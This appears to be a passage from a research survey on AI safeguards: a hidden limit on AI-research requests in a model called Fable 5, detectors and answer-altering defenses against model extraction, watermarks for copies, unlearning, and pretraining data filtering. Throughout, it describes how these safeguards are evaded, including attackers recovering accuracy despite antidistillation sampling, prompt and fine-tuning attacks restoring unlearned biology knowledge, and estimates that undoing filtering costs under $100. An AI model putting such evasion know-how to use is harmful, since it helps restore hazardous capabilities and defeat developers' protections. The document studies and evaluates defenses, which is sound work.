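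AI researchers reacted angrily. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* reports that the researcher Nathan Lambert called the plan "appalling" and Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI policy, called it "shockingly hostile". The secrecy drew more criticism than the idea of restricting the model. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* accepts that Anthropic was entitled to impose its visible cyber and biology filters, though they were frustrating, and treats the hidden limit as the damaging part. Critics told Fortune (2026) that a tool should either do what users ask or tell them it won't.

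The hidden limit also prevented independent testing. A researcher who received a poor answer could not tell whether the model had made a mistake or the safeguard had intervened. Nobody outside Anthropic could check the 0.03% estimate, count the harmless requests affected or notice if the limit gradually broadened. Any comparison of Fable 5 with other models on AI research tasks would have been unreliable. Safety researchers had particular reason to worry, because much of their work involves training and modifying language models.

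Anthropic's reason for the secrecy, reproduced in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026), was that users can probe a visible safeguard, so the company must spend time making it robust. It said an invisible one can have a narrower target, which allows a faster launch with very few false alarms. The argument is plausible, since knowing when a safeguard has acted helps someone trying to defeat it. But honest evaluators need the same information, and an invisible safeguard hides it from them too.

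The policy lasted about two days. Anthropic apologized for making "the wrong tradeoff" and announced that flagged requests would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8, as flagged cyber and biology requests did. Anthropic recorded the change in a revised system card on June 11.

The restriction remained, and some critics wanted Anthropic to abandon it. Fortune (2026) reported that Jeremy Howard, cofounder of the nonprofit research group Fast.ai, had proposed almost the opposite policy. He argued that the company with the best model should not use it for frontier AI work, while everyone else should have access to it.

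Visible fallbacks also made testing harder. According to *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems*, several independent organizations could not fully evaluate Fable 5 because it refused some of their prompts or passed them to Opus 4.8. The fallback rate on ProgramBench, a programming benchmark, was 100%. Some testers also withheld their private questions because of the data retention rule. But when a fallback is visible, testers can at least report which results came from the weaker model.

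### Detecting copiers from their questions

Anthropic has published no results for its distillation classifier, so the best public evidence on such defenses comes from experiments with open-weight models and public data. *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (Liu, Guo and Dong, 2026) tested whether a provider could recognize copying from the text of the queries alone. Its detector evaluates a whole batch of queries together because a single query reveals very little.

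The detector first converts each query into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It then compares a new batch with past traffic that the provider believes to be normal, using a measure called maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

MMD² = average similarity within batch A + average similarity within batch B − 2 × average similarity between A and B

The result is close to zero if the two batches contain similar mixtures of questions, and it rises as the mixtures diverge. To set the alarm threshold, the researchers compared many pairs of normal batches and chose the level that 95% of the results stayed below. The provider therefore needs no examples of copying in advance.

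In June the team reported tests on 14 combinations of copying traffic and normal traffic, with 1,500 queries in each batch. The detector raised false alarms on 0.3% of normal batches and caught every batch that consisted entirely of copying. It caught 93.7% of batches in which a tenth of the queries were copying, but only 59% when a twentieth were. In one setting, copiers who tried to be less conspicuous reduced the detection rate at that lowest share from 84% to 70%, but doing so also reduced the accuracy of their copy from 76% to 67%.

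These are good results, but they depend on clean records of normal traffic. When the researchers replaced 5% of the queries in those records with copying queries, the false alarm rate rose to 63%. A provider that had failed to notice an earlier copying campaign could have such queries in its records.

A broader test in October, with the same lead author, gave less favorable results. *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared six extraction methods and ten defenses, including the June detector, usually with 1,000 queries for each copy. The June detector flagged all 20 batches from one extraction method and none of the 20 from another. An older detector flagged 100% and 5% of the batches from those two methods.

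The detector probably failed in October mainly because the questions in the undetected method closely resembled normal traffic, which is also the explanation the October paper gives. Any detector that reads only the questions has this basic weakness, because someone who wants ordinary answers can often get them by asking ordinary questions. The October batches contained only 50 queries, but batch size was probably a smaller factor, since the detector still caught nearly all undiluted copying with batches of 100 in the June tests.

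Neither test used payment details, timing or connections between accounts, which are available to a real provider and gave Anthropic much of its evidence in February. Detection in practice could therefore be considerably better than these results suggest, but Anthropic's published cases can't show how much better, because they include only the campaigns it found.

### Making the answers harder to learn from

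Jiang tested nine ways of changing a teacher's answers before the copier receives them. The teacher was Qwen3-14B and the student was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, both open-weight models from Alibaba. The student trained on answers to 10,000 prompts: 3,000 in mathematics, 3,000 in programming and 4,000 general instructions. The table gives the strongest version of each defense. Its last column shows how much each defense harms honest customers, measured as the average drop in the teacher's scores.

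| Defense | Copy's mathematics score | Copy's programming score | Copy's conversation score (out of 10) | Average loss in the teacher's scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8% | 91.5% | 8.20 | None |
| Rewording every answer | 69.4% | 90.2% | 8.41 | 7% |
| Making 30% of answers wrong | 66.6% | 93.9% | 7.63 | 10% |
| Cutting answers to 512 tokens (short pieces of text) | 64.4% | 93.3% | 8.10 | 5% |
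| Removing the reasoning | 31.4% | 93.9% | 7.74 | 31% |

Removing the reasoning was the only method that weakened the copy much, and it did so only in mathematics. Jiang suggests that programming was unaffected because working code already contains the logic of its solution. Removing the reasoning also made the teacher much worse for customers, as its own mathematics score fell from 78.4% to 12.6%. The harm may be smaller in commercial products that keep a model's reasoning separate from its answer, because they can hide or summarize the reasoning and still give the customer a full explanation.

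The October benchmark tested three more elaborate ways of altering answers, each against three extraction methods. The largest drop in the copy's average accuracy was 3.5 percentage points. In the other eight combinations, the copy lost about one point at most, and in two of these it improved slightly.

Both studies may underestimate what a defense can achieve, because the students were already capable before they saw the teacher's answers. Jiang's results table omits the student's score before training, so it is unclear how much the student learned from the teacher. In October the researchers also varied the number of queries from 100 to 10,000 for four extraction methods. Average accuracy rose by 0.6 points for one method and fell for the other three. If a hundred times as many answers make so little difference, most of the copy's measured ability probably came from its earlier training,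 which a defense can't take away. These experiments are also far smaller than a campaign of 13 million exchanges against a frontier model, where the copier has much more to gain.

Libon and colleagues argue more generally that a defense can look strong or nearly useless depending on what the tester assumes about the attacker. They propose that every test specify how many queries the attacker can make, how many different prompts the attacker has, and which features of the service are available. Most earlier evaluations assumed an attacker who asked each question once and trained on the answers as received.

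Libon and colleagues demonstrated this with antidistillation sampling, a defense that subtly changes the teacher's choice of words to make a student trained on them less accurate. In the original evaluation, it reduced the student's accuracy by about 40% and the teacher's by about 20%. Libon and colleagues repeated the test with the same models and 5,231 school mathematics problems. At the three weakest of five settings, an attacker with twice as many queries as problems recovered almost all of the student's lost accuracy. With up to four times as many queries and one extra feature that some services offer, the attacker recovered nearly all of it at every setting.

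A provider can't easily solve this by limiting queries. If a defense makes answers worse, honest customers will also have to ask again, so the limit must allow for their extra queries. Libon and colleagues estimated how many queries such customers would need and gave the attacker the same number. At the stronger settings, that number alone was enough for a nearly complete recovery.

They warn that a provider, a court or a regulator might rely on a defense that has passed only the easier kind of test. Their experiment covers one defense and small models, so it doesn't show that every such defense would fail, but it does mean that a provider should state what kind of attacker it has tested against. Anthropic has not done this for its distillation classifier.

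### Proving that a model is a copy

A provider that can't prevent copying may still want to prove that it happened. The October benchmark included three ways of marking the teacher's answers. The marks had little effect on the quality of the answers as training material, but they often failed to carry over to the student. One produced no signal with two of the three extraction methods. Attempts to remove the marks had mixed success and damaged the copy, in the worst case reducing its accuracy from about 60% to 49%.

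One of the marking schemes had a more serious fault. For one extraction method, its test gave a positive result that chance alone would produce about once in 40 million times. The test gave almost the same result for a student model trained on unmarked answers, so it was evidently responding to something other than the mark.

The researchers also tried a method that needs no marks, which measures how often a suspect model chooses the same answers as the teacher on a set of test questions. They compared each of three copies with each of four models that were not copies. The copy matched the teacher more often in only two of the 12 pairs, whereas guessing would have produced about six. The comparison was hard because three of the four other models came from the same developer as the teacher and may have resembled it for that reason. But real disputes will often involve models with similar training,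 and a provider that relied on this test could accuse the wrong company.

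## Experiments that erase knowledge after training

Developers have a body of knowledge to remove in biology and chemistry, but not in model extraction. Unlearning works on a finished model, so a developer can try it even if tests reveal a danger shortly before release.

Much of the research measures success with the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a set of 4,157 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, explain that experts wrote questions about topics close to the most dangerous knowledge so that the test would be safe to publish. Each question has four options, so guessing scores about 25%. Researchers also measure general knowledge, usually with MMLU, an exam covering 57 subjects. Ideally, unlearning lowers the WMDP score to about 25% and leaves the MMLU score unchanged.

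### Two ways to make a model forget

RMU (Representation Misdirection for Unlearning) disturbs the model's internal signals. As a network reads a text, each layer passes on a long list of numbers that represents the text so far. RMU retrains a few layers so that forget-domain text produces meaningless numbers, while other text produces nearly the same numbers as before. The training minimizes this quantity:

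RMU loss = ‖h(forget text) − c·u‖² + α × ‖h(retain text) − h₀(retain text)‖²

Here h is the list of numbers in the model being altered, h₀ is the list in the original model, and u is a fixed random list scaled by c. The first term shrinks as the altered model's list for forget-domain text approaches c times u. The second term stays small if the model processes everything else as it did before, and α sets the balance between the two terms.

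MaxEnt, short for "maximizing entropy", works on the model's predictions instead. On forget-domain text, MaxEnt trains the model to give every possible next piece of text the same probability, so that the model no longer favors the right continuation:

MaxEnt loss = distance from uniform predictions on forget text + ordinary prediction loss on retain text

Early results looked promising. Li and colleagues tested a first version of RMU, then called CUT, on the open-weight model Zephyr-7B. Its biology score fell from 65.5% to 29.3%, while its MMLU score fell only from 58.5% to 57.0%. Attempts to read the missing answers from the model's internal signals did little better than guessing. The main visible side effect was that the model also lost knowledge of neighboring subjects, including much of its introductory virology.

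The team applied unlearning to biology and cybersecurity but not to chemistry, because it was unsure that the safety benefit would outweigh the damage to the model's general abilities.

### Hidden or erased?

Fine-tuning an unlearned model on material from the domain it was meant to forget can reveal leftover knowledge, but a higher score afterwards is ambiguous, because the model may have learned the answers from the new material.

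Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, avoided this problem by using facts that give almost no information about one another, such as the years of different historical events. They applied unlearning to a set of these facts, retrained the model on 628 of them and tested it on the other 157. The retraining could not have taught the model those 157 answers, so if its score on them recovered, the knowledge must have survived in the weights and the unlearning had only hidden it.

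They checked this reasoning with randomly generated birthdays. A model that had never seen the birthdays scored at most 31.2% on the test set after the same retraining, so training on some birthdays helped little with the rest.

The main experiments used Llama 3 8B, an open-weight model from Meta, and three unlearning methods, including RMU. Deeb and Roger considered only unlearned versions that had kept at least 95% of their accuracy on general material. On facts from pretraining, these versions recovered at least 88% of the accuracy that the original model reached after the same retraining. Even when stronger unlearning with RMU cut the model's general accuracy to 25% in one test, retraining still brought back much of the knowledge it was meant to remove.

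Two of the three methods were much more thorough at removing the birthdays, which the researchers had taught the model by fine-tuning. The recovery rate for these methods was below 35%. Experiments that add facts to a model and then erase them may therefore make unlearning look more durable than it is for dangerous knowledge, most of which comes from pretraining.

The test is better at detecting failed erasure than at confirming that erasure worked. A low recovery rate could mean that the method erased the knowledge, or that it hid each fact separately. The test also requires independent facts, so it can't easily be used for a skill such as programming. Even if the knowledge is gone, the erasure might not last. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) gives constructed examples in which a model has no information about the excluded material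 but can still acquire the ability in a single training step.

### Comparison with refusal training

*An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Łucki, Wei and colleagues, 2024) examines whether unlearning is harder to undo than refusal training. Its test model, Zephyr-7B, scored 64.4% on the biology questions without protection. RMU reduced this to 29.9%, and refusal training on the same topics reduced it to 27.9%.

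The researchers then fine-tuned each model on just ten examples from the retain domain, which did not contain the hazardous material. The score rose to 61.6% with RMU and 57.0% with refusal training, so RMU was slightly easier to undo. With a third method, negative preference optimization (NPO), the score reached only 52.7%, but NPO had already lowered the model's MMLU score by six points.

Specially written prompts also raised the RMU model's score to 53.9%, without any change to its weights. The researchers developed these prompts with full access to the model, which customers of a hosted model would not have. RMU makes a model write gibberish on hazardous topics, and the prompts that did best on the test did not always restore its ability to hold a conversation.

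*Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports a broader comparison of eight unlearning methods, applied to a version of Llama 3 8B and tested with 11 attacks. Five attacks changed only the prompt, and six tampered with the model's weights or internal signals. The table gives results for the original model and four of the methods.

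| Model | Biology score | After the best prompt attack | After the best tampering attack | Conversation score (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 70% | 75% | 71% | 7.8 |
| RMU | 26% | 34% | 57% | 6.8 |
| Representation rerouting | 26% | 28% | 66% | 7.6 |
| Erasure of Language Memory | 24% | 38% | 71% | 7.6 |
| Tamper Attack Resistance | 28% | 29% | 36% | 1.2 |

The fine-tuning attacks used at most 16 training steps and 128 examples. For six of the eight methods, a single step raised the biology score by more than 25 points. Only Tamper Attack Resistance, which was designed to withstand fine-tuning, held up well, but the resulting model struggled to write fluently and would have been of little use.

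Prompts were much less effective than tampering, which is the best evidence that unlearning offers some protection in a hosted model. But this protection may be weaker than the table suggests. The best prompt attack on RMU reached 34% here and 53.9% in the study by Łucki and colleagues. The two teams used different models, but Łucki and colleagues also tailored their prompts to the weaknesses of unlearning, as a determined attacker would try to do.

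### Newer methods and independent retests

Researchers have since proposed methods meant to make erasure survive retraining. *Faithful Dual-constrained Erasure for Robust LLM Safety Alignment* (2026) attributes earlier failures to training that teaches a model to suppress knowledge instead of erasing it. Its method limits which parts of the network can change to prevent this suppression, and the paper reports significantly better results than earlier methods.

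Such claims are hard to compare. *TamperBench* (2026), which tested 21 open-weight models with nine kinds of tampering, describes a crisis in the field's evaluations because each study chooses its own attacks, assumptions about the attacker and measures of success. A defense that withstands the attack its designers expected can still fail against a simpler one. In *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) retested safeguards against fine-tuning, using two simple attacks that involve no training. Attack success rates rose from below 10% to between 16% and 96%. These tests measured compliance with harmful requests in general, not biological knowledge.

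In November 2026 the AI company Reflection published one of the most recent tests, *Selective Capability Removal in Open-Weight Models* (Proud and Fram, 2026). The researchers looked for a method that would remove one ability, spare related ones and withstand attack. They used harmless subjects, such as geography and the programming language Perl, and models with up to 8 billion parameters. None of the existing methods they tested met all three requirements.

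Some knowledge survived but did not show up in answers to ordinary questions. After the deepest RMU edits, models often failed to favor the correct answer in one type of geography test, but identified it every time when the question took another form. These edits also did too much damage to other abilities.

Removing a skill without harming similar ones was just as difficult. When Proud and Fram applied RMU to every layer of a model, the share of Perl problems it solved fell from 45.5% to 11.4% within six training steps. Such a sudden drop makes it hard to stop training at the right moment. In other runs, the model got worse at Bash, another programming language, before it had lost its Perl ability. Editing a single layer worked more smoothly and spared the other languages in all five runs. But each of those models regained at least half of its lost Perl performance after training on eight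 examples.

Even saving the model can weaken a removal. Released models usually store each weight less precisely than the version in training, and rounding can cancel small changes. With two other unlearning methods, Proud and Fram found that the versions in training had lost 2.3 to 7.2 times as much of the target ability as the saved copies, on one measure. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) notes that compressing a model can accidentally revive unlearned knowledge. Developers therefore need to test the exact version they intend to release.

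Proud and Fram conclude that unlearning "cannot carry an open-weight safety case on its own today". Their experiments didn't involve real biological knowledge or the largest models, so they can't rule out that unlearning works better in those cases. But Proud and Fram tested different subjects and newer models than the 2024 and 2025 studies did, and found the same basic weaknesses.

### Training a fresh model on the unlearned one

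In the most promising remedy, a developer applies distillation to its own model. Copiers use the same process to extract commercial models. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) tried to remove Korean from a small model that had learned both English and Korean. For comparison, they trained a second model on English alone.

The researchers then trained the bilingual model to imitate the English-only model until the two gave almost identical answers. An unlearning method that changed only a model's outputs could hardly do better. Yet when they trained both models on Korean, the formerly bilingual one learned it much faster. A new model with random starting weights, trained to imitate the same English-only answers, learned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model.

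The difference must come from the weights, since all three models behaved almost identically before the retraining. Imitation had changed what the bilingual model wrote but left traces of Korean inside it, while the new model had no such traces. This is why tests of a model's answers alone can't show whether unlearning has lasted.

In practice, a developer has no perfect model to imitate, so Lee and colleagues used models that had undergone ordinary unlearning, including RMU and MaxEnt. Training a fresh model on these models' outputs again made the removal last longer, but the result depended on the quality of the initial unlearning. In an arithmetic experiment that aimed to remove multiplication and division but keep addition and subtraction, MaxEnt kept 80% accuracy on the retained tasks and RMU only 62%. The fresh model trained on the RMU version was also less resistant to relearning.

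Starting again from random weights takes a lot of computing, so the team developed a compromise called UNDO, which partly scrambles the unlearned model's weights and then repairs the model by training it on the unlearned version's answers. More scrambling makes the removal more durable, but the repair then requires more computing. At its strongest setting, UNDO matched the durability of a model trained from scratch on perfectly filtered data, using 60–80% of the computing and labels for only 0.01% of the pretraining data.

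Those figures come from the language and arithmetic experiments. On the WMDP biology and cybersecurity questions, UNDO slowed relearning in Gemma-2-2B, a small open-weight model from Google, but the model's MMLU score was 4.88% lower on average. Some other methods offered a similar balance between resistance to relearning and general ability. Lee and colleagues suspect they trained the model too little during the repair, which used an amount of text equal to 0.015% of its original pretraining data. More training might reduce the damage, but it would also take away much of unlearning's savings in compute. The extra compute would be easiest to justify for a company that already planned to distill its model into a smaller one.

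### When unlearning is worth using

Ordinary unlearning needs little data. Che and colleagues used no more than 1,600 short passages from the forget domain and a similar number from the retain domain. But it is also easy to undo, which makes it a poor safeguard for an open-weight model.

The case for unlearning is stronger when a company hosts its own model, because users who get past the classifiers face another obstacle. Li and colleagues suggested offering an unlearned model to the public and the original to approved researchers. The company could also protect models that customers fine-tune through its service. *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era* (2026) presents a method called K-FADE that does not withstand full fine-tuning, but the company can restore much of its effect by applying the same edit again.

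There is less evidence for even this limited use in chemistry. Łucki and colleagues did not try to unlearn chemistry, but they recorded chemistry scores for two of their NPO models. The model that had unlearned biology scored 37.0%, compared with 41.1% for the model that had unlearned cybersecurity. Removing biology therefore seems to have left most of the chemistry knowledge in place, and a developer would have to target chemistry separately.

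Developers who can plan for removal before pretraining have more durable options. In experiments by Roland and colleagues, data filtering and removable modules both withstood fine-tuning substantially better than unlearning did.

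## Experiments that leave the material out of training

Unlearned models tend to regain lost capabilities quickly because much of the knowledge remains in their weights. A model trained on filtered data should have little of that knowledge to begin with, so anyone who wants the missing capability has to train the model to acquire it. Several experiments have measured how much training that takes.

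### Choosing what to remove

Pretraining collections contain hundreds of millions of documents, too many for people to read or for a large model to check without a lot of computing. *Deep Ignorance* therefore filtered them in two stages. A program first searched every document for terms taken from texts on hazardous biology. Documents with fewer than two of these terms, about 92% of the total, went straight into the training data. The rest went to a small classifier, which judged from context whether each one was about hazardous or ordinary biology. The classifier used less than 1% of the computing needed to train the model.

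A developer can also skip the classifier and discard every document the word search catches. The strictest filter in *Deep Ignorance* did this and removed 8.4% of the pretraining documents. The team tried both versions in the last phase of training, where the classifier let through nearly half of the documents that the word search had caught.

Chen and colleagues, at Anthropic, compared six kinds of classifier. Claude 3.5 Sonnet with written instructions was the most accurate on artificial test documents, but it was too expensive to run on a whole pretraining collection, so the team used a much smaller model trained for the task. Adding Sonnet as a second step did not help, and the resulting model scored slightly higher on dangerous questions than a model with no filtering, perhaps because real documents differ from the artificial ones.

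Both teams kept or removed whole documents. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) instead filtered individual tokens, because a few informative phrases can appear in a document about something else. GPT-2, an early language model, for example, picked up some basic French from short quotations in English documents. A token filter hides only the relevant words. In their tests, it removed as much of the unwanted subject as a document filter did and did less damage to a neighboring subject.

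### What the filtered models lost

Anthropic's filter had a modest effect. Chen and colleagues trained pairs of medium-sized models, one on the full data and one on the filtered data, and gave them multiple-choice questions from WMDP. The score fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Since guessing scores 25%, the team counts this as a reduction of a third:

(33.7 − 30.8) ÷ (33.7 − 25) = 2.9 ÷ 8.7 ≈ 33%

Scores in programming, prose and harmless biology and chemistry did not fall significantly. But even the unfiltered model scored only 8.7 points above guessing, and the filtered model kept two-thirds of that margin. The study is the only one of these experiments to cover chemistry, but it gives a single score for all the weapons subjects, so it doesn't show how well filtering works for chemistry alone.

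*Deep Ignorance* targeted a narrower area of knowledge, and its unfiltered model was more capable in that area. The team trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens each, which was enough for the unfiltered one to answer about half of the WMDP biology questions. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on that test, so the team dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. It also made a harder version in which the model rates each possible answer separately, without seeing the others.

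On the harder version, the filtered models did no better than guessing. On the multiple-choice questions they scored lower than the unfiltered model, but not as low as models treated with circuit breaking, an unlearning method that scrambles a model's internal signals on harmful text. The team found no damage to unrelated abilities. To lower the scores further, it also added false information about hazardous biology to the training data, but this did not help, and in many cases the scores went up.

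Rathi and Radford lacked the resources to train models large enough to have dangerous abilities, so they tried to remove medical knowledge while keeping knowledge of biology, the most closely related subject. With token filtering, their largest model, at 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing. With filtering of whole documents, the fraction was about one-thirtieth. With either kind of filter, the model scored near chance on two medical exams. Token filtering also slightly reduced its biology scores, but not its scores in other subjects.

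A model trained without material on a subject may still try to answer questions about it. One filtered model described bone cysts as a type of bacteria. Developers would usually prefer the model to decline, and Rathi and Radford found that it can learn to, although some researchers had worried that a model can't learn to refuse what it doesn't understand. After the same refusal training, a model trained with medical words blanked out refused health questions twice as often as the unfiltered model and still answered ordinary requests. But a model trained with whole documents filtered out refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones.

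### Teaching the subject back

The main claim for filtering is that it withstands further training. *Deep Ignorance* tested this by fine-tuning its models on two passes through 24,453 documents about the filtered subject. This took about 10,000 training steps and 305 million tokens, more than in any earlier study of this kind that it could find. Existing unlearning methods had failed within several hundred steps, often much sooner. Throughout the fine-tuning, the filtered models were more resistant than the models with circuit breaking.

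The team also fine-tuned the models on ordinary Wikipedia text. Circuit breaking quickly stopped working, although the text had nothing to do with hazardous biology. The filtered models' scores did not change. This resistance to fine-tuning matters for businesses that adapt an open-weight model to their own work, because they could remove a less durable safeguard by accident.

The University of Oxford's (2025) announcement of the study quoted co-author Stephen Casper as saying that the model "had no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities, even after further training attempts". The paper is more cautious. It describes 10,000 training steps as not very much in absolute terms, and notes that someone who can run 100 steps can run a few thousand more at little extra cost.

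Rathi and Radford found a smaller advantage for document filtering. They measured how many tokens of medical text each model had to be trained on to match an unfiltered one. At 1.8 billion parameters, a model trained on text with the medical words blanked out needed 13 times as many tokens as one that had undergone unlearning with RMU, but a model trained on filtered documents needed only 1.5 times as many. Medicine comes up in all kinds of writing, so a document filter probably misses more of it than of a specialized subject such as hazardous virology. How well filtering withstands retraining may therefore depend on how easily the subject can be separated from other text.

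In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) tried to make filtering more durable by using some of the removed documents during training. Their method trains the model on filtered data in the normal way, but after every 50 steps it takes one step in the opposite direction on the most strongly medical of the removed documents, which makes the model worse at predicting them. Glarou and Jaggi then measured how much medical text each model needed to match an unfiltered model of the same size.

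| Parameters | Document filtering alone | Token filtering | Document filtering, then RMU | Document filtering with DETER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 million tokens | 0.16 million | 0.17 million | 0.39 million |
| 224 million | 0.12 million tokens | 0.18 million | 0.17 million | 0.47 million |
| 521 million | 0.12 million tokens | 0.18 million | 0.16 million | 1.58 million |
| 1.03 billion | 0.10 million tokens | 0.23 million | 0.15 million | 2.09 million |

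In the largest model, restoring the removed capability took more than 20 times as much retraining with DETER as with filtering alone. The difference was only threefold in the smallest model, so the trend with size is encouraging. DETER damaged the model's knowledge of biology slightly more than filtering alone did, but it did very little damage to general knowledge.

But 2.09 million tokens is very little text, about 0.01% of the model's pretraining data. Every model in the study caught up with its unfiltered counterpart. Glarou and Jaggi tested only medicine and small models, so it is unclear whether the trend would continue in larger models or hold for hazardous subjects.

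### Protein models with the viruses left out

Developers already filter the training data of specialized biology models, which learn from biological sequences instead of ordinary text and are usually released with open weights. Evo 2's developers left out the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals and plants, when they trained this DNA model. ESM3-open's developers left a large set of viral proteins out of the training data for their protein model. Scale, an AI data company, reported with several universities and safety groups that harmful knowledge may persist in such models and that common techniques can recover it. However, outsiders could not tell how much of the lost ability had returned in Evo 2, because there was no unfiltered version to compare it with.

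In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) solved this problem by training models both with and without the material. The team, which included researchers from the UK's AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, used the design of ESM-2, a widely used protein model, in five sizes from 8 million to 3 billion parameters. For each size, they trained one model on a public collection of about 50 million protein sequences and others on filtered copies. The narrowest filter removed proteins from viruses that infect humans, about 0.1% of the collection. The widest removed all viral proteins and their close relatives, about 4.8%.

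The researchers tested the models on three kinds of task. The models filled in hidden parts of a sequence, as they had been trained to do. They also predicted which mutations would impair a protein and which distant parts of its chain touch when it folds. All three tasks have peaceful uses, such as vaccine research, and none directly measures the ability to cause harm.

Filtering made the models worse at viral proteins and barely changed their performance on other proteins. At 650 million parameters, the widest filter raised the loss on hidden parts of viral sequences by 0.161, and the narrowest raised it by 0.102. The loss on other proteins changed by no more than 0.008 with any filter at any model size. The widest filter removed 42 times as many sequences as the narrowest but had only about 1.6 times the effect, although the benefit of a wide filter grew with model size.

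Filtering reduced performance on viral proteins more in larger models. For mutations, the team compared each model's ranking with laboratory measurements, using a score on which 1 means perfect agreement. Filtering made no clear difference to the viral score in the three smaller sizes, but reduced it by 0.068 at 650 million parameters and by 0.124 at 3 billion, because the unfiltered models improved more with size. Between the smallest and the largest size, the unfiltered model gained 0.196 on viral proteins and the filtered one only 0.071. On other proteins the two gained almost the same amount, 0.232 and 0.231. The folding task showed a similar pattern, with accuracy on viral proteins 2.8 percentage points lower in the largest filtered model.

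By these measures the filter was effective and selective, but it was not durable. When the researchers fine-tuned the filtered models on the excluded viral sequences, average performance on the hidden-sequence and mutation tasks reached the level of the unfiltered models at every model size. Fine-tuning slightly reduced performance on other proteins, but by much less than it improved performance on viral ones.

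### From computing to dollars

The team measured the computation used for retraining in exaFLOPs, or units of 10¹⁸ arithmetic operations. The hidden-sequence task in the largest model required the most computation, between 14 and 24 exaFLOPs. The range is wide because the researchers tested this model at only four points during retraining. It had not fully recovered after 14 exaFLOPs but had by 24.

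To turn this into a price, they started from the speed of an H100, a common AI chip, which can perform 989 trillion operations per second at most. Real training runs reach only part of that speed, and the team assumed 34%:

989 trillion × 0.34 ≈ 336 trillion operations per second

336 trillion × 3,600 seconds ≈ 1.21 exaFLOPs per hour

14 ÷ 1.21 ≈ 12 hours, and 24 ÷ 1.21 ≈ 20 hours

At a rental price of $4 an hour for the chip, the total cost is $47–79. (The published figures use unrounded hours.) The same rate gives approximate costs for the smaller models.

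| Parameters | Computing needed to recover | Approximate price |
|---|---|---|
| 8 million and 35 million | Under 0.04 exaFLOPs | Under 15 cents |
| 150 million | 0.29–0.44 exaFLOPs | $1–1.50 |
| 650 million | 4.1–4.6 exaFLOPs | $14–15 |
| 3 billion | 14–24 exaFLOPs | $47–79 |

These costs are for the hidden-sequence task. Recovering the ability to predict mutations cost less, at roughly $16–23 (4.8–7.1 exaFLOPs) for the largest model.

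The largest model was trained on about 315 billion tokens in pretraining and at most 1.3 billion in retraining. At the same rates, pretraining such a model from scratch would cost around $19,000. Someone who downloads the filtered model and retrains it to restore the missing capability spends less than 0.5% of that, so the release would still save them nearly all of the computing.

### Much harder to undo, and still cheap

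Maiwald and colleagues describe filtering as the most tamper-resistant safeguard developed so far and say that undoing it takes orders of magnitude more computing than undoing unlearning or refusal training. They also estimate that anyone could undo it in the *Deep Ignorance* models for less than $100. Both claims can be true because undoing unlearning costs almost nothing.

The four retraining runs in *Deep Ignorance* took about 17 hours on two H200 chips. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that a single full run takes close to 10 chip-hours, which costs $50 at $5 per chip-hour. The run had 10,000 steps, so each step cost about half a cent, and undoing a safeguard that fails after 100 steps would cost about 50 cents. Undoing filtering would take the full 10,000 steps, a hundred times as many, but would still cost only about $50.

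DETER is a more extreme case. At the rates in the protein study, retraining a model of about a billion parameters on 2.09 million tokens would cost roughly four cents, compared with a fraction of a cent if the model had only been protected by filtering. The twentyfold improvement is scientifically interesting, but at this model size the cost is still too low to deter anyone.

The $50 estimate could be somewhat low. Maiwald and colleagues treat 10,000 steps of retraining as the amount needed to restore the lost performance, but *Deep Ignorance* presents it as the amount its models withstood. If the models had not fully regained that performance by the end of the run, restoring all of it would cost more.

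A stronger reply is that these prices cover only renting chips, and the attacker also needs suitable training material. According to *Deep Ignorance*, the WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 to make, and they contain only relatively harmless stand-ins for dangerous knowledge. The team suggests that good retraining data could cost an attacker tens of thousands of dollars and require expert help. The team doesn't know how good the data would have to be, and a smaller or rougher collection might be enough.

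This reply is much weaker for protein models, because most of the relevant sequences are in public databases. However, when Maiwald and colleagues filtered out only some groups of viruses, the models became worse mainly at those groups and did not readily recover the missing information from the viruses that remained. Controlling access to the most dangerous sequence data could therefore make a filtered model harder to restore, but the controls would have to cover copies already in circulation.

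Maiwald and colleagues acknowledge that some people who might misuse a model lack the skill to fine-tune one. Leaving the material out of training therefore protects against novices working alone. It offers little protection once a skilled person has restored the missing capability and shared the model, since everyone else can then download it.

Nobody has published a comparable retraining test on a frontier model. Larger models cost more to retrain because each token requires more computing. If a model a thousand times larger than the biggest protein model needed the same number of tokens, retraining it would cost about $80,000 instead of about $80. That would stop many individuals but not a state or a well-funded group. This estimate is rough because language models differ from protein models, and many large language models use only part of their network for each token.

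The true cost could also be lower than the published estimates, because each team tried only a limited set of attacks. Maiwald and colleagues think cheaper ones plausibly exist. They also trained each model only once and stopped well short of the original ESM-2's training length. The effect of filtering was still growing when they stopped, so longer training might have left a larger gap to close.

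### Whether size makes recovery harder

Filtering has a greater effect on larger models when they are tested before any attack. Rathi and Radford found this for medicine, and Maiwald and colleagues found it for viral proteins. Unfiltered models learn more about the subject as they get larger, while filtered ones mostly don't.

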